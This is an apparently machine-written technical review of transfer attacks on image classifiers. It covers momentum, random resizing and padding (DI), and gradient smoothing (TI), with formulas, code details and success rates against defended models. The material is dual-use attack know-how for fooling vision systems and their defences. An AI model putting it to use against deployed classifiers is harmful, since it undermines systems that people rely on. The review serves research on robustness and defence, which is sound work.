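# Input transformations for transferable adversarial examples: input diversity, translation invariance, scale invariance and their successors

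## Transfer attacks and the overfitting problem

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "turtle" or "rifle". Small changes to those values can make it return the wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to cause a misclassification, often so slightly that a person looking at the picture notices nothing. The modification is called the perturbation.

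Finding a perturbation is easy for an attacker who has the network's parameters, because the gradients show which way to change each pixel. Attackers outside the organisation that runs a classifier usually lack this access, but they can exploit transferability, which means that some adversarial examples computed on one network also fool another. According to Kurakin and colleagues, between a few percent and almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the dataset. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and hopes that it also fools a target model, whose parameters and gradients are not. Most of this literature studies a strict version in which the attacker also sends no trial queries to the target.

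The perturbation budget ε limits how much each pixel value may change, usually to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that the tested model misclassifies. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class, it is the share that the model assigns to that class. Attacks in this section are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

### Three ways to follow the gradient

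Let x be the clean image, y its correct label and f the surrogate. The loss J(f(x), y), normally the cross-entropy, is a number that grows as the surrogate's confidence in the correct label falls. The attacker looks for an adversarial image x^adv that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; J(f(x^{adv}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

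The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute change in any one pixel value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this in a single step by pretending that the loss is a linear function of the pixels:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big)$$

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so practically every pixel value moves by the full ε. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The loss isn't linear over a distance of 16, so the step often raises it less than a linear estimate from the gradient would suggest.

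The iterative version (I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}^{\epsilon}_{x}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x^{adv}_t), y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x^{adv}_0 = x$$

Here t is the step number and α is the step size, usually ε divided by the number of steps. If a pixel value differs from its original by more than ε, Clip sets it to the nearest value within that limit.

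Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition that Google Brain organised, and most of the methods in this literature build on it:

$$d_t = \nabla_x J(f(x^{adv}_t), y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}^{\epsilon}_{x}\big\{x^{adv}_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

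The vector d is the surrogate's gradient at the current step. The vector g accumulates these gradients, starting from zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the previous g is kept at each step. Each gradient is divided by its norm ‖d‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because gradients vary in magnitude from step to step and one large gradient would otherwise dominate g. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the usual setting, g is the sum of all normalised gradients so far. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

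### Stronger on the surrogate, weaker elsewhere

I-FGSM, which takes ten small steps where FGSM takes one large step, fools the surrogate more often, but its perturbations can transfer less well to other models. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations on Inception-v3, a convolutional image classifier, for 1,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 itself on 67.1% of the images and I-FGSM on 99.9%. On Inception-v4, a related network not used to compute the perturbations, FGSM succeeded on 26.7% of the images and I-FGSM on only 20.7%.

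The reversal is easy to reproduce. It appears in the original momentum paper, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports it on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 15. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, measures it again with a different surrogate, ResNet-50. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate on the surrogate, then on the target.

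| Experiment | Surrogate → target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 72.3% / 28.2% | 100.0% / 22.8% | 100.0% / 48.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 64.6% / 23.5% | 99.9% / 14.8% | 99.9% / 36.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Inception-v3 → Inception-v4 | 67.1% / 26.7% | 99.9% / 20.7% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 49.2% / 54.6% | 99.6% / 36.5% | 99.9% / 57.9% |

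Researchers usually attribute the poor transfer of iterative attacks to overfitting. FGSM underfits the surrogate because its linear approximation is poor. I-FGSM greedily climbs to the nearest local maximum of the loss, which may depend on quirks of the surrogate's decision boundary that no other network shares. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 at a fixed perturbation budget, I-FGSM's success rate on unseen networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed roughly constant. They also found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM, which is consistent with momentum carrying the search past maxima specific to the surrogate.

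*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* also suggests that momentum may improve transfer by making perturbations larger. Under I-FGSM, a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and ends up well short of the maximum change of 16. Momentum steadies the direction, so the overall perturbation is larger under the same cap. Size could also explain part of FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. But it can't explain everything, because FGSM already changes nearly every pixel by the maximum, and MI-FGSM still beats it by 20 percentage points in the first row of the table.

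### The analogy with training

The term "overfitting" is borrowed from model training, where engineers fit a network's parameters to training data with an optimiser and use separate test data to check whether the network generalises. Dong and colleagues proposed that an attack has the same structure, and Lin and colleagues spelled out the analogy. The perturbation corresponds to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. On this view, attacking a single surrogate is like training on a single example, so one should expect the attack to generalise poorly.

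The analogy suggests two remedies. One is a better optimiser, such as one that uses momentum. The other is more data, which taken literally means more surrogates. In the momentum paper, an attack on three networks at once (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152) fooled Inception-v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best of the three used alone. This fits the analogy well, but somebody has to train every extra surrogate and the attacker has to run it.

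People who train image classifiers face a similar shortage, and they get round it with data augmentation. They resize, crop or rotate the images they have to give the network more varied training data. Xie and colleagues based their method on this practice. They were also motivated by a finding from work on defences that simple image transformations often make an adversarial example harmless. A perturbation that stops working after a slight resize presumably depends on something fragile, and an attacker can use the resized image as a hard case to optimise against.

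The analogy is a loose explanation. It doesn't specify which transformations should help or how strong they should be, and researchers have since tested rival explanations.

### Averaging the loss over transformations

Most of the methods that follow this route share one objective. Let T be a transformation, for instance a resize or a shift, drawn at random from some distribution 𝒟. The attacker maximises the expected loss over the transformed versions of the image, under the same budget as before:

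$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(f(T(x^{adv})), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Nobody computes this expectation exactly. At each step the attacker draws N transformations, makes N transformed copies of the current adversarial image and averages their gradients:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(f(T_i(x)), y)\Big|_{x = x^{adv}_t}$$

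This average replaces the single gradient in the MI-FGSM update. Each copy requires one gradient evaluation (a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate), so a step with N copies takes about N times as much computation as a plain one. Some methods set N to 1, draw a new transformation at every step, and rely on momentum to average the gradients across steps.

The gradient in this formula is taken with respect to the untransformed image, since that is what the attacker will submit. The surrogate, however, only ever sees T(x). The chain rule connects the two. Write u = T(x) for the transformed copy:

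$$\nabla_x J(f(T(x)), y) = \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

The Jacobian matrix ∂T/∂x gives how much each pixel of the copy changes when each pixel of the original changes. Its transpose maps gradients with respect to the copy back to gradients with respect to the original. Once the random draw has been made, many transformations have the form T(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are constant. The Jacobian is then A.

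If T halves the brightness, A is half the identity matrix, so the gradient is halved. If T shifts the picture three pixels to the right, the transpose shifts the gradient three pixels to the left, so each entry lines up with its original pixel. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) write out this case in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. If T pads the picture with a black border, the transpose discards the gradient on the border, because no original pixel affects it. If T resizes the picture, each pixel of the copy is a weighted mix of a few original pixels, and the gradient flows back to those pixels with the same weights. The only strict requirement is that T be differentiable, but it should also preserve the correct label y. Otherwise, the attacker raises the loss on a picture that y no longer describes.

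Before this objective was used in transfer attacks, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it as Expectation over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They wanted adversarial images that would still work when printed and photographed from new angles, which ordinary ones tend not to do. They maximised the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over random rotations, rescalings, shifts, lighting changes and noise, with a penalty for visible difference from the original. For adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, the classifier chose the intended class under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints.

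All of those experiments attacked Inception-v3 with gradients from Inception-v3. They show that one perturbation can survive a wide range of transformations on a known network, but the formula does not guarantee that it will also survive a change of network. Xie and colleagues draw this distinction. They aimed to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, and robustness to transformation was only the means. Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, but a transfer attacker has to work within a fixed ε.

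### The usual test bed and the defences

The standard images come from the NIPS 2017 competition that MI-FGSM won. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers gathered pictures that no public dataset had used, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept another 5,000 for the final. Attacks in the competition had to work with perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Most research papers use 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and 10 steps of size 1.6, and Wang and colleagues still use those settings in 2026.

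Not every paper follows them. Xie and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and the momentum paper all drew their own samples from the ImageNet validation set. Lin and colleagues also report 16 steps of size 1.6, but their rule of dividing ε by the number of steps gives 1.6 only for 10 steps. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, where differences of a few points mean little.

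*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing with human judges whether adversarial images look natural, rejects the competition set partly because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited. Another reason is that a model should classify the clean images correctly, since otherwise some images counted as successful attacks are ones the model already got wrong.

Much of the later evidence concerns defended targets, and the same few defences keep coming back:

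- Ensemble adversarial training adds to the training data perturbations computed in advance on other models, and it produced the targets written Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens.
- PGD adversarial training trains a model on strong perturbations computed against itself as it learns, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point within the budget.
- The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which its developers trained on 14 kinds of attack according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), subtracts an estimate of the perturbation before the classifier sees the image.
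- Random resizing and padding changes the size and position of the incoming image at random, in the hope of breaking the perturbation's alignment.
- JPEG compression throws away fine detail, and some of the perturbation with it.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label, which allows a statistical guarantee against sufficiently small perturbations.
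- The purifier NRP passes the image through a network trained to remove perturbations.
- The purifier DiffPure adds noise to the image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise.

Momentum alone rarely fools adversarially trained models. In tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate fooled Inc-v3ens3 15.1% of the time and IncRes-v2ens 7.8% of the time. The tests used only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

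Success rates against adversarially trained models are harder to interpret. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against such a model, though their scores on the undefended VGG-16 are more than 20 points apart. This is probably because the defended model misclassifies many of these images even without perturbation, since adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. If so, almost all of the 40% success rate may come from errors the model would make without an attack.

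## Random resizing and padding (DI)

Random resizing and padding began as a defence. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) put two random layers in front of a trained classifier. The first resizes the 299×299-pixel image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels. The second pads it with zeros to 331×331, splitting the padding at random between opposite edges. Together, the layers can transform an image in 12,528 different ways. The classifier needs no retraining and loses little accuracy on clean images. With the layers, Inception-v3 correctly classified 97.3% of a set of images on which it had made no errors without them.

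The layers worked very well against some iterative attacks. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small perturbation, cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. With the random layers in place, accuracy on the same adversarial images was 96.9%. In another test, enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels alone raised accuracy under C&W from 2.6% to 97.8%. The layers were less effective against FGSM, raising accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4% with a budget of 10. Part of the difference is probably that a perturbation just big enough to cross the decision boundary, like those C&W looks for, stops working after a small change to the image.

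The same paper also tested a method close to the later attack. Xie and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the layers and optimised each perturbation against 21 fixed resizing and padding patterns at once, then tested it on random ones. Accuracy under C&W dropped to 62.9%, so a perturbation that works under a few patterns often works under others that the attacker never tried. The following year, the group studied whether perturbations also work across networks.

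### One step of the attack

Xie and colleagues named the attack version input diversity, or DI. At every step the attacker transforms the current adversarial image with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$T(x;p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{pad}(\mathrm{resize}(x)) & \text{with probability } p\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

DI replaces the plain gradient in I-FGSM or MI-FGSM with the gradient of J(f(T(x;p)), y). With p = 0, it reduces to the underlying attack. The main experiments used p = 0.5, a perturbation budget of 15 and a step size of 1. In tests, resizing with padding produced more transferable examples than rotating or flipping the image.

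The released code, *attack.py*, draws a whole number from 299 to 329 as the new side length, enlarges the image to that size, and pads the result to 330 pixels per side. It enlarges by nearest-neighbour sampling, which repeats some pixels. If the draw is 314, 15 of the 299 rows (about every twentieth) appear twice, as do 15 of the columns. That leaves 16 pixels to fill in each direction, which the code splits at random, for example 5 above and 11 below, 9 on the left and 7 on the right. The padding value is 0, which is mid-grey because pixel values in this code run from −1 to 1.

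The surrogate processes the 330-pixel picture as it is, and the backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel in it. These gradients have to return to the 299-pixel original:

- The original pixel in row 100, column 200 (counting from 0) appears once in the padded picture, in row 111, column 220. It takes the gradient found there.
- Its diagonal neighbour in row 99, column 199 lies where a repeated row crosses a repeated column. It appears four times, in rows 109 and 110 and columns 218 and 219, and receives the sum of four gradients. If they are 3, −1, 2 and 1 in some unit, the original pixel gets 5.
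- The border has 10,304 positions that match no original pixel, and their gradients drop out.

The attacker adds the resulting 299-pixel gradient to the momentum sum, if there is one, and changes each pixel value by 1 in the direction of the result's sign. The next step starts from the updated 299-pixel image with a new random draw.

Unlike Expectation over Transformation, DI draws one transformation per step instead of averaging over several. The code allows 10,416 combinations of size and position, and an attack of 18 steps with p = 0.5 samples about nine of them. Momentum partly compensates for the small sample, although each gradient it carries over was computed on a slightly different image. DI needs one gradient evaluation per step, like MI-FGSM, on an image with at most 22% more pixels, while many later methods need five or more.

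### Transfer from a single surrogate

Xie and colleagues used only images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The surrogate in the table is Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inc-v3ens3 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
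| DI without momentum | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| DI with momentum | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 14.3% | 7.0% |

On Inception-v4, DI adds 20.7 percentage points to I-FGSM and momentum adds 21.8. Together they add 49.1, more than the sum of the two. If both corrected the same fault, we would expect the combined gain to be smaller than the sum, so this is decent evidence that they help in different ways.

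Success rates are much lower on defended targets. On IncRes-v2ens, DI raises I-FGSM's success rate from 1.5% to 2.8%, which is still below plain FGSM's. Adding momentum raises it to 7.0%. Changing the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 helps more. DI with momentum then fools IncRes-v2ens 19.0% of the time and Inception-v4 76.5% of the time.

Attacking several surrogates at once raises success rates further. In another experiment, the attacks used six of the seven networks as surrogates and the seventh as the target. Against IncRes-v2ens, MI-FGSM succeeded 15.8% of the time, DI without momentum 30.4%, and the two combined 39.4%. DI alone beat momentum alone, the reverse of the order in the table. But the six surrogates included Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, which had the same kind of defensive training as the target, so the attack was optimized partly against similar models.

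DI also works with attacks outside the sign-gradient family. On 1,000 images, adding it to C&W raised the success rate from 5.7% to 16.8% for adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4.

### How often to transform

Xie and colleagues varied the transformation probability p from 0 to 1 in the six-surrogate setting. As p rose, success on the held-out target network rose and success on the surrogates fell. A small p produced a large gain on the target with only a small loss on the surrogates. At p = 1, the surrogates never process the untransformed image, which is the one the attacker will submit, so some loss on them is expected.

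They therefore advise setting p to 1 when the target is entirely unfamiliar, and to an intermediate value when the attacker faces a mixture of known and unknown networks. This advice assumes surrogates like theirs. *The Scissors Effect* reports that raising p lowers transfer when the surrogate is robustly trained. The exact value may not matter much between the extremes. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a referee's summary of *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models*, which presents a later resizing attack, describes p as having little effect except at 0 and 1.

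When Xie and colleagues raised the number of steps from 15 to 31, DI without momentum transferred better throughout, whereas plain I-FGSM gets worse with more steps. DI with momentum also improved, except on adversarially trained targets, where the extra steps did not help. This looks like what the overfitting account predicts, since more steps mean more data if each step uses a new version of the image.

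Larger perturbations may explain part of the effect, as they may with momentum. With a step size of 1 and a budget of 15, a pixel can reach the budget in 15 steps only if every step has the same sign. Random transformations presumably make sign changes more common, and longer runs allow pixels to reach the budget despite them.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, made 1,000 adversarial images each with I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI (with momentum), then shifted, rescaled and rotated the finished images and measured the loss on Inception-v3, the surrogate. Without any transformation, DI's images had the lowest loss of the three. Under transformation, the loss of I-FGSM's images dropped steeply, while that of DI's images changed slowly. Stability under shifts and rescaling is close to guaranteed because DI applies both when it generates the images,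 but stability under rotation, which DI doesn't apply, suggests a somewhat broader robustness. These results concern only the surrogate, so they don't by themselves explain transfer.

### Results against the 2017 competition defences

For a harder test, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the top three defences from the NIPS 2017 competition and added three of the organisers' baseline networks as targets. They used the winning attack's setup, MI-FGSM run for 10 steps on eight surrogates, and added DI with p = 0.4. The perturbation budget varied at random from batch to batch, as in the competition. The average success rate over the six targets was 73.0% with DI, against 66.4% for MI-FGSM alone.

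| Target | MI-FGSM | DI with momentum | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser (HGD, first place) | 14.9% | 20.0% | +5.1 |
| Random resizing and padding (second place) | 45.7% | 69.8% | +24.1 |
| Anil Thomas's defence (third place) | 46.6% | 64.4% | +17.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.3% | 93.3% | −4.0 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 95.4% | 92.4% | −3.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 98.7% | 97.9% | −0.8 |

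The average of 73.0% isn't very informative because the three baseline networks were all among the eight surrogates. Their rows therefore measure success on known models, where DI slightly lowers the success rate. On the three defences, the mean rises from 35.7% to 51.4%, a gain of 15.7 points, compared with 6.6 points across all six targets. Gains as large as those on the second and third defences are unlikely to be due to chance. MI-FGSM's official competition results on the same six targets averaged 64.2%, about two points below the rerun, and the group attributed that gap to the random budgets.

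DI's biggest gain is against the defence that resizes and pads, which is the group's own competition entry. That defence drew side lengths from 310 to 330 pixels, flipped images at random and averaged the classifier's output over 30 patterns. An attack computed with a transformation is likely to work well against a defence that uses it. The attacker also had the gradients of IncRes-v2ens, the classifier behind the random layers, so this row provides little evidence about transfer to an unknown network. It is a fairly clean measure of how much protection the layers add to a known one. MI-FGSM fooled the bare network 95.4% of the time and the protected one 45.7% of the time, a gap of about 50 points. DI narrowed the gap to about 23 points.

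Anil Thomas's defence is better evidence that DI generalises, because it applies JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming to the image. Xie and colleagues describe these as significantly different from their own transformation. That seems a little overstated, since shifting and zooming are much of what resizing and padding do, but compression and rotation are certainly different.

DI achieved little against the denoiser. That defence doesn't depend on misaligning the perturbation, so making the perturbation robust to misalignment may not help. DI without momentum did slightly better, at 22.7%.

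DI would probably have met the competition's time limit. Kurakin and colleagues report a limit of 500 seconds per 100 images and a median of 423 seconds for the winning untargeted attack. DI's slightly larger images on 40% of the steps might have raised that to about 460 seconds. Averaging over even two random draws per step would have exceeded the limit.

### Larger sizes, and code that shrinks the image

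The original DI enlarges images by at most 10%. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, argue that it can't safely go much further, because the surrogate's output deteriorates on images well above its normal input size. Their variant, Resized-Diverse-Inputs, transforms the image at every step, so it doesn't need p. It pads the image to a much larger frame, up to 500 pixels, then resizes the whole frame back to 299 before the surrogate processes it.

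The last change makes the resizing shrink the picture instead of enlarging it. If the frame is 500 pixels and the random side is 400, shrinking the frame to 299 leaves the picture with a side of about 239, surrounded by padding. With this frame, the side ranges from 179 to 299 over all possible draws, so the surrogate gets the picture at its normal size or smaller.

The resized version of DI doesn't work well on its own. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success rates fell as the frame grew from 320 to 500 pixels, with or without momentum. They rose with frame size only when Zou and colleagues added TI, which smooths the gradient with a kernel. Against defended targets, replacing DI with the resized version in the TI combination raised success from 38.1% to 46.1% on IncRes-v2ens and from 38.1% to 48.3% on the denoiser.

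Large resizing leaves rows and columns of zeros in the gradient, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this striped gradient loses less information when TI blurs it. The results fit this explanation, but apart from varying the frame size, they tested the three changes only together, so it's hard to say which one is responsible for the improvement. The advantage also nearly vanished with four surrogates, where the success rate rose from 78.5% to 79.1% on IncRes-v2ens and fell from 83.0% to 82.1% on the denoiser. A version that combines five frame sizes at every step needs more computation but did better, at 88.2% and 90.5%.

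Some code that carries the original name also shrinks the image. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, gives its DI attack a default resize factor of 0.9, which turns a side of 299 pixels into 269. Tutorial code on awesome-davian also shrinks the image, by a factor of 0.9355 in its example, and keeps the frame size unchanged. This is practical because the surrogate always receives its expected input size.

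But the two versions transform the image differently. Enlarging by nearest-neighbour sampling keeps every original pixel and repeats some of them. Shrinking from 299 to 269 pixels the same way drops about 19% of the original pixels, which then get no gradient at that step. Smoother interpolation would blend neighbouring pixels instead. Shrinking may well be just as effective. According to the PeerJ referee's summary, success rises whether the image becomes larger or smaller than 299 pixels, but this is second-hand evidence about a related attack, not a direct comparison of the two versions of DI.

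Other defaults could matter more. The Torchattacks version runs without momentum and with a perturbation budget of 8, so a researcher who keeps these settings gets a much weaker baseline than the 63.9% attack in the first table. The library's TI attack also applies DI with a default probability of 0.5, so resizing may contribute to results labelled "TI".

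## Translation invariance by smoothing the gradient (TI)

DI gained only five points against the denoiser HGD, and it rarely fooled the ensemble adversarially trained models from a single surrogate. Dong and colleagues designed the translation-invariant method (TI) for these defended targets in 2019, in a separate paper from the momentum one that Yinpeng Dong also led. In code, TI adds one operation to an existing attack, blurring the surrogate's gradient before each step. The argument for blurring starts from shifted copies of the image.

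### From shifted images to one convolution

Let T_ij be the transformation that shifts a picture by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, where i and j each run from −k to k. The attacker gives every shift a weight w_ij and maximises the weighted sum of the losses, under the usual budget:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J(f(T_{ij}(x^{adv})), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

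This is the averaged objective from Expectation over Transformation, with a fixed list of shifts in place of random draws. It has (2k+1)² terms, so k = 7 requires 225 gradient evaluations per step, or 2,250 for a ten-step attack.

The chain rule moves each term's gradient back into line with the original pixels. At the current image x̂,

$$\nabla_x J(f(T_{ij}(x)), y)\Big|_{x=\hat x} = T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=T_{ij}(\hat x)}\Big)$$

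Apart from pixels that fall off the edge, this is exact. But it saves no work, because the gradient inside the brackets is different for every shift. The assumption enters at this point. Dong and colleagues take the gradient at a shifted image to be nearly the same as the gradient at the original:

$$\nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=T_{ij}(\hat x)} \approx \nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=\hat x}$$

If so, the attacker can compute one gradient, make 225 shifted versions of it, and average those with the weights w_ij. Averaging shifted versions of a grid of numbers is what a convolution does, so the whole sum collapses into

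$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J(f(\hat x), y)\big) = W * \nabla_x J(f(\hat x), y), \qquad W_{i,j} = w_{-i,-j}$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, and W is a kernel of (2k+1) × (2k+1) weights. The minus signs in the index make no difference in practice, since all the kernels in the paper are symmetric. To combine TI with momentum, the attacker replaces the gradient d in the MI-FGSM update with its smoothed version:

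$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{W * d_t}{\|W * d_t\|_1}$$

Each step still needs only one gradient evaluation, and the convolution costs very little by comparison.

### What the assumption requires

Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by the translation invariance of convolutional networks, which tend to recognise an object wherever it sits in the picture. They acknowledge that real networks have this property only approximately, so they limit the shifts to 10 pixels. To check that this limit is small enough, they shifted 1,000 clean images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, ran them through four normally trained networks, and averaged the loss over all images for each shift. The resulting loss surfaces were fairly flat.

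This check measures losses rather than the gradients that the assumption is about. The loss can stay constant as the image shifts even if the gradient at each pixel changes completely. Averaging over 1,000 images could also hide large changes on individual ones.

There is a more serious problem, which is that perfect translation invariance would make the kernel pointless. Suppose the loss at T_ij(x) equalled the loss at x for every image. Differentiating both sides gives

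$$T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_u J(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=T_{ij}(\hat x)}\Big) = \nabla_x J(f(x), y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}$$

That is, the gradient would shift with the image. After the backward shift, all 225 terms would be identical, and their weighted average would be the plain gradient, with no smoothing. The convolution formula instead requires the gradient to stay fixed while the image shifts. Both conditions can hold only if shifting the gradient by a few pixels barely changes it, in which case it is already smooth and convolving it with the kernel changes it little. Since the kernel changes success rates a lot, at least one of the two conditions must be far from true for real networks.

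The derivation therefore explains poorly why TI works, though this doesn't make TI a worse attack. The argument is also weaker for vision transformers, because they cut the image into a fixed grid of patches, and even a small shift changes which pixels share a patch.

### One row of pixels

Take a row of five pixels with the gradient (3, −1, 2, −4, 1), and smooth it with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), counting values beyond the ends as zero. The second entry becomes ¼·3 + ½·(−1) + ¼·2 = 0.75. Doing the same for the others gives this:

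| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Sign | + | − | + | − | + |
| Smoothed gradient | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Sign | + | + | − | − | − |

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient value. Without smoothing, neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, which looks like fine grain. Smoothing makes the first two pixels brighter and the other three darker. Over a whole image, this produces soft blotches. In Dong and colleagues' pictures, the blotches get larger as the kernel grows.

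Smoothing makes the surrogate's loss rise more slowly, because pixels 2, 3 and 5 now move against their own gradients. By the linear estimate, a step of size α raises the loss by 11α when every pixel follows its own gradient (3 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 1), but only by 3α after smoothing (3 − 1 − 2 + 4 − 1). The slower progress at each step is usually acceptable in an iterative attack, which fools the surrogate on nearly every image anyway.

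### Which kernel, and how wide

Dong and colleagues compare three kernels. In each case the attacker rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

- The uniform kernel gives every shift the same weight, 1/(2k+1)².
- The linear kernel has weights proportional to (1 − |i|/(k+1)) · (1 − |j|/(k+1)). For k = 1, a single row of it is the (¼, ½, ¼) of the example.
- The Gaussian kernel has weights proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2σ²).

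The paper sets σ to k/√3 and gives the resulting kernel radius as 3σ, but these are inconsistent. In a 15×15 kernel, k is 7, so k/√3 is about 4.0 and 3σ would be about 12 pixels, well outside the kernel. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3, or about 2.3. Public code uses k/3. The attack library ARES comes from Tsinghua University, as does TI, and thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.tta* puts the outermost points of the kernel exactly three standard deviations from the centre. The documentation in thu-ml's *ares.attack package* lists a length of 15 and a radius of three standard deviations as the defaults for TI, and *attacker.py*, a reimplementation on GitHub, builds its Gaussian the same way. The √3 is therefore probably a slip for 3. Using the printed formula gives a noticeably wider blur, with the weight at a shift of k pixels along one axis at 22% of the central weight instead of 1%.

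Dong and colleagues compared the kernels on eight defended targets, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the standard budget and number of steps. The targets were the three ensemble adversarially trained models, HGD, random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, Anil Thomas's third-placed entry in the 2017 competition, and total variance minimisation (TVM), which rebuilds the image with less variation between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the average success rate over all eight.

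| Kernel | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Uniform | 23.5% | 26.8% | 29.8% |
| Linear | 27.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian | 24.8% | 29.5% | 41.1% |

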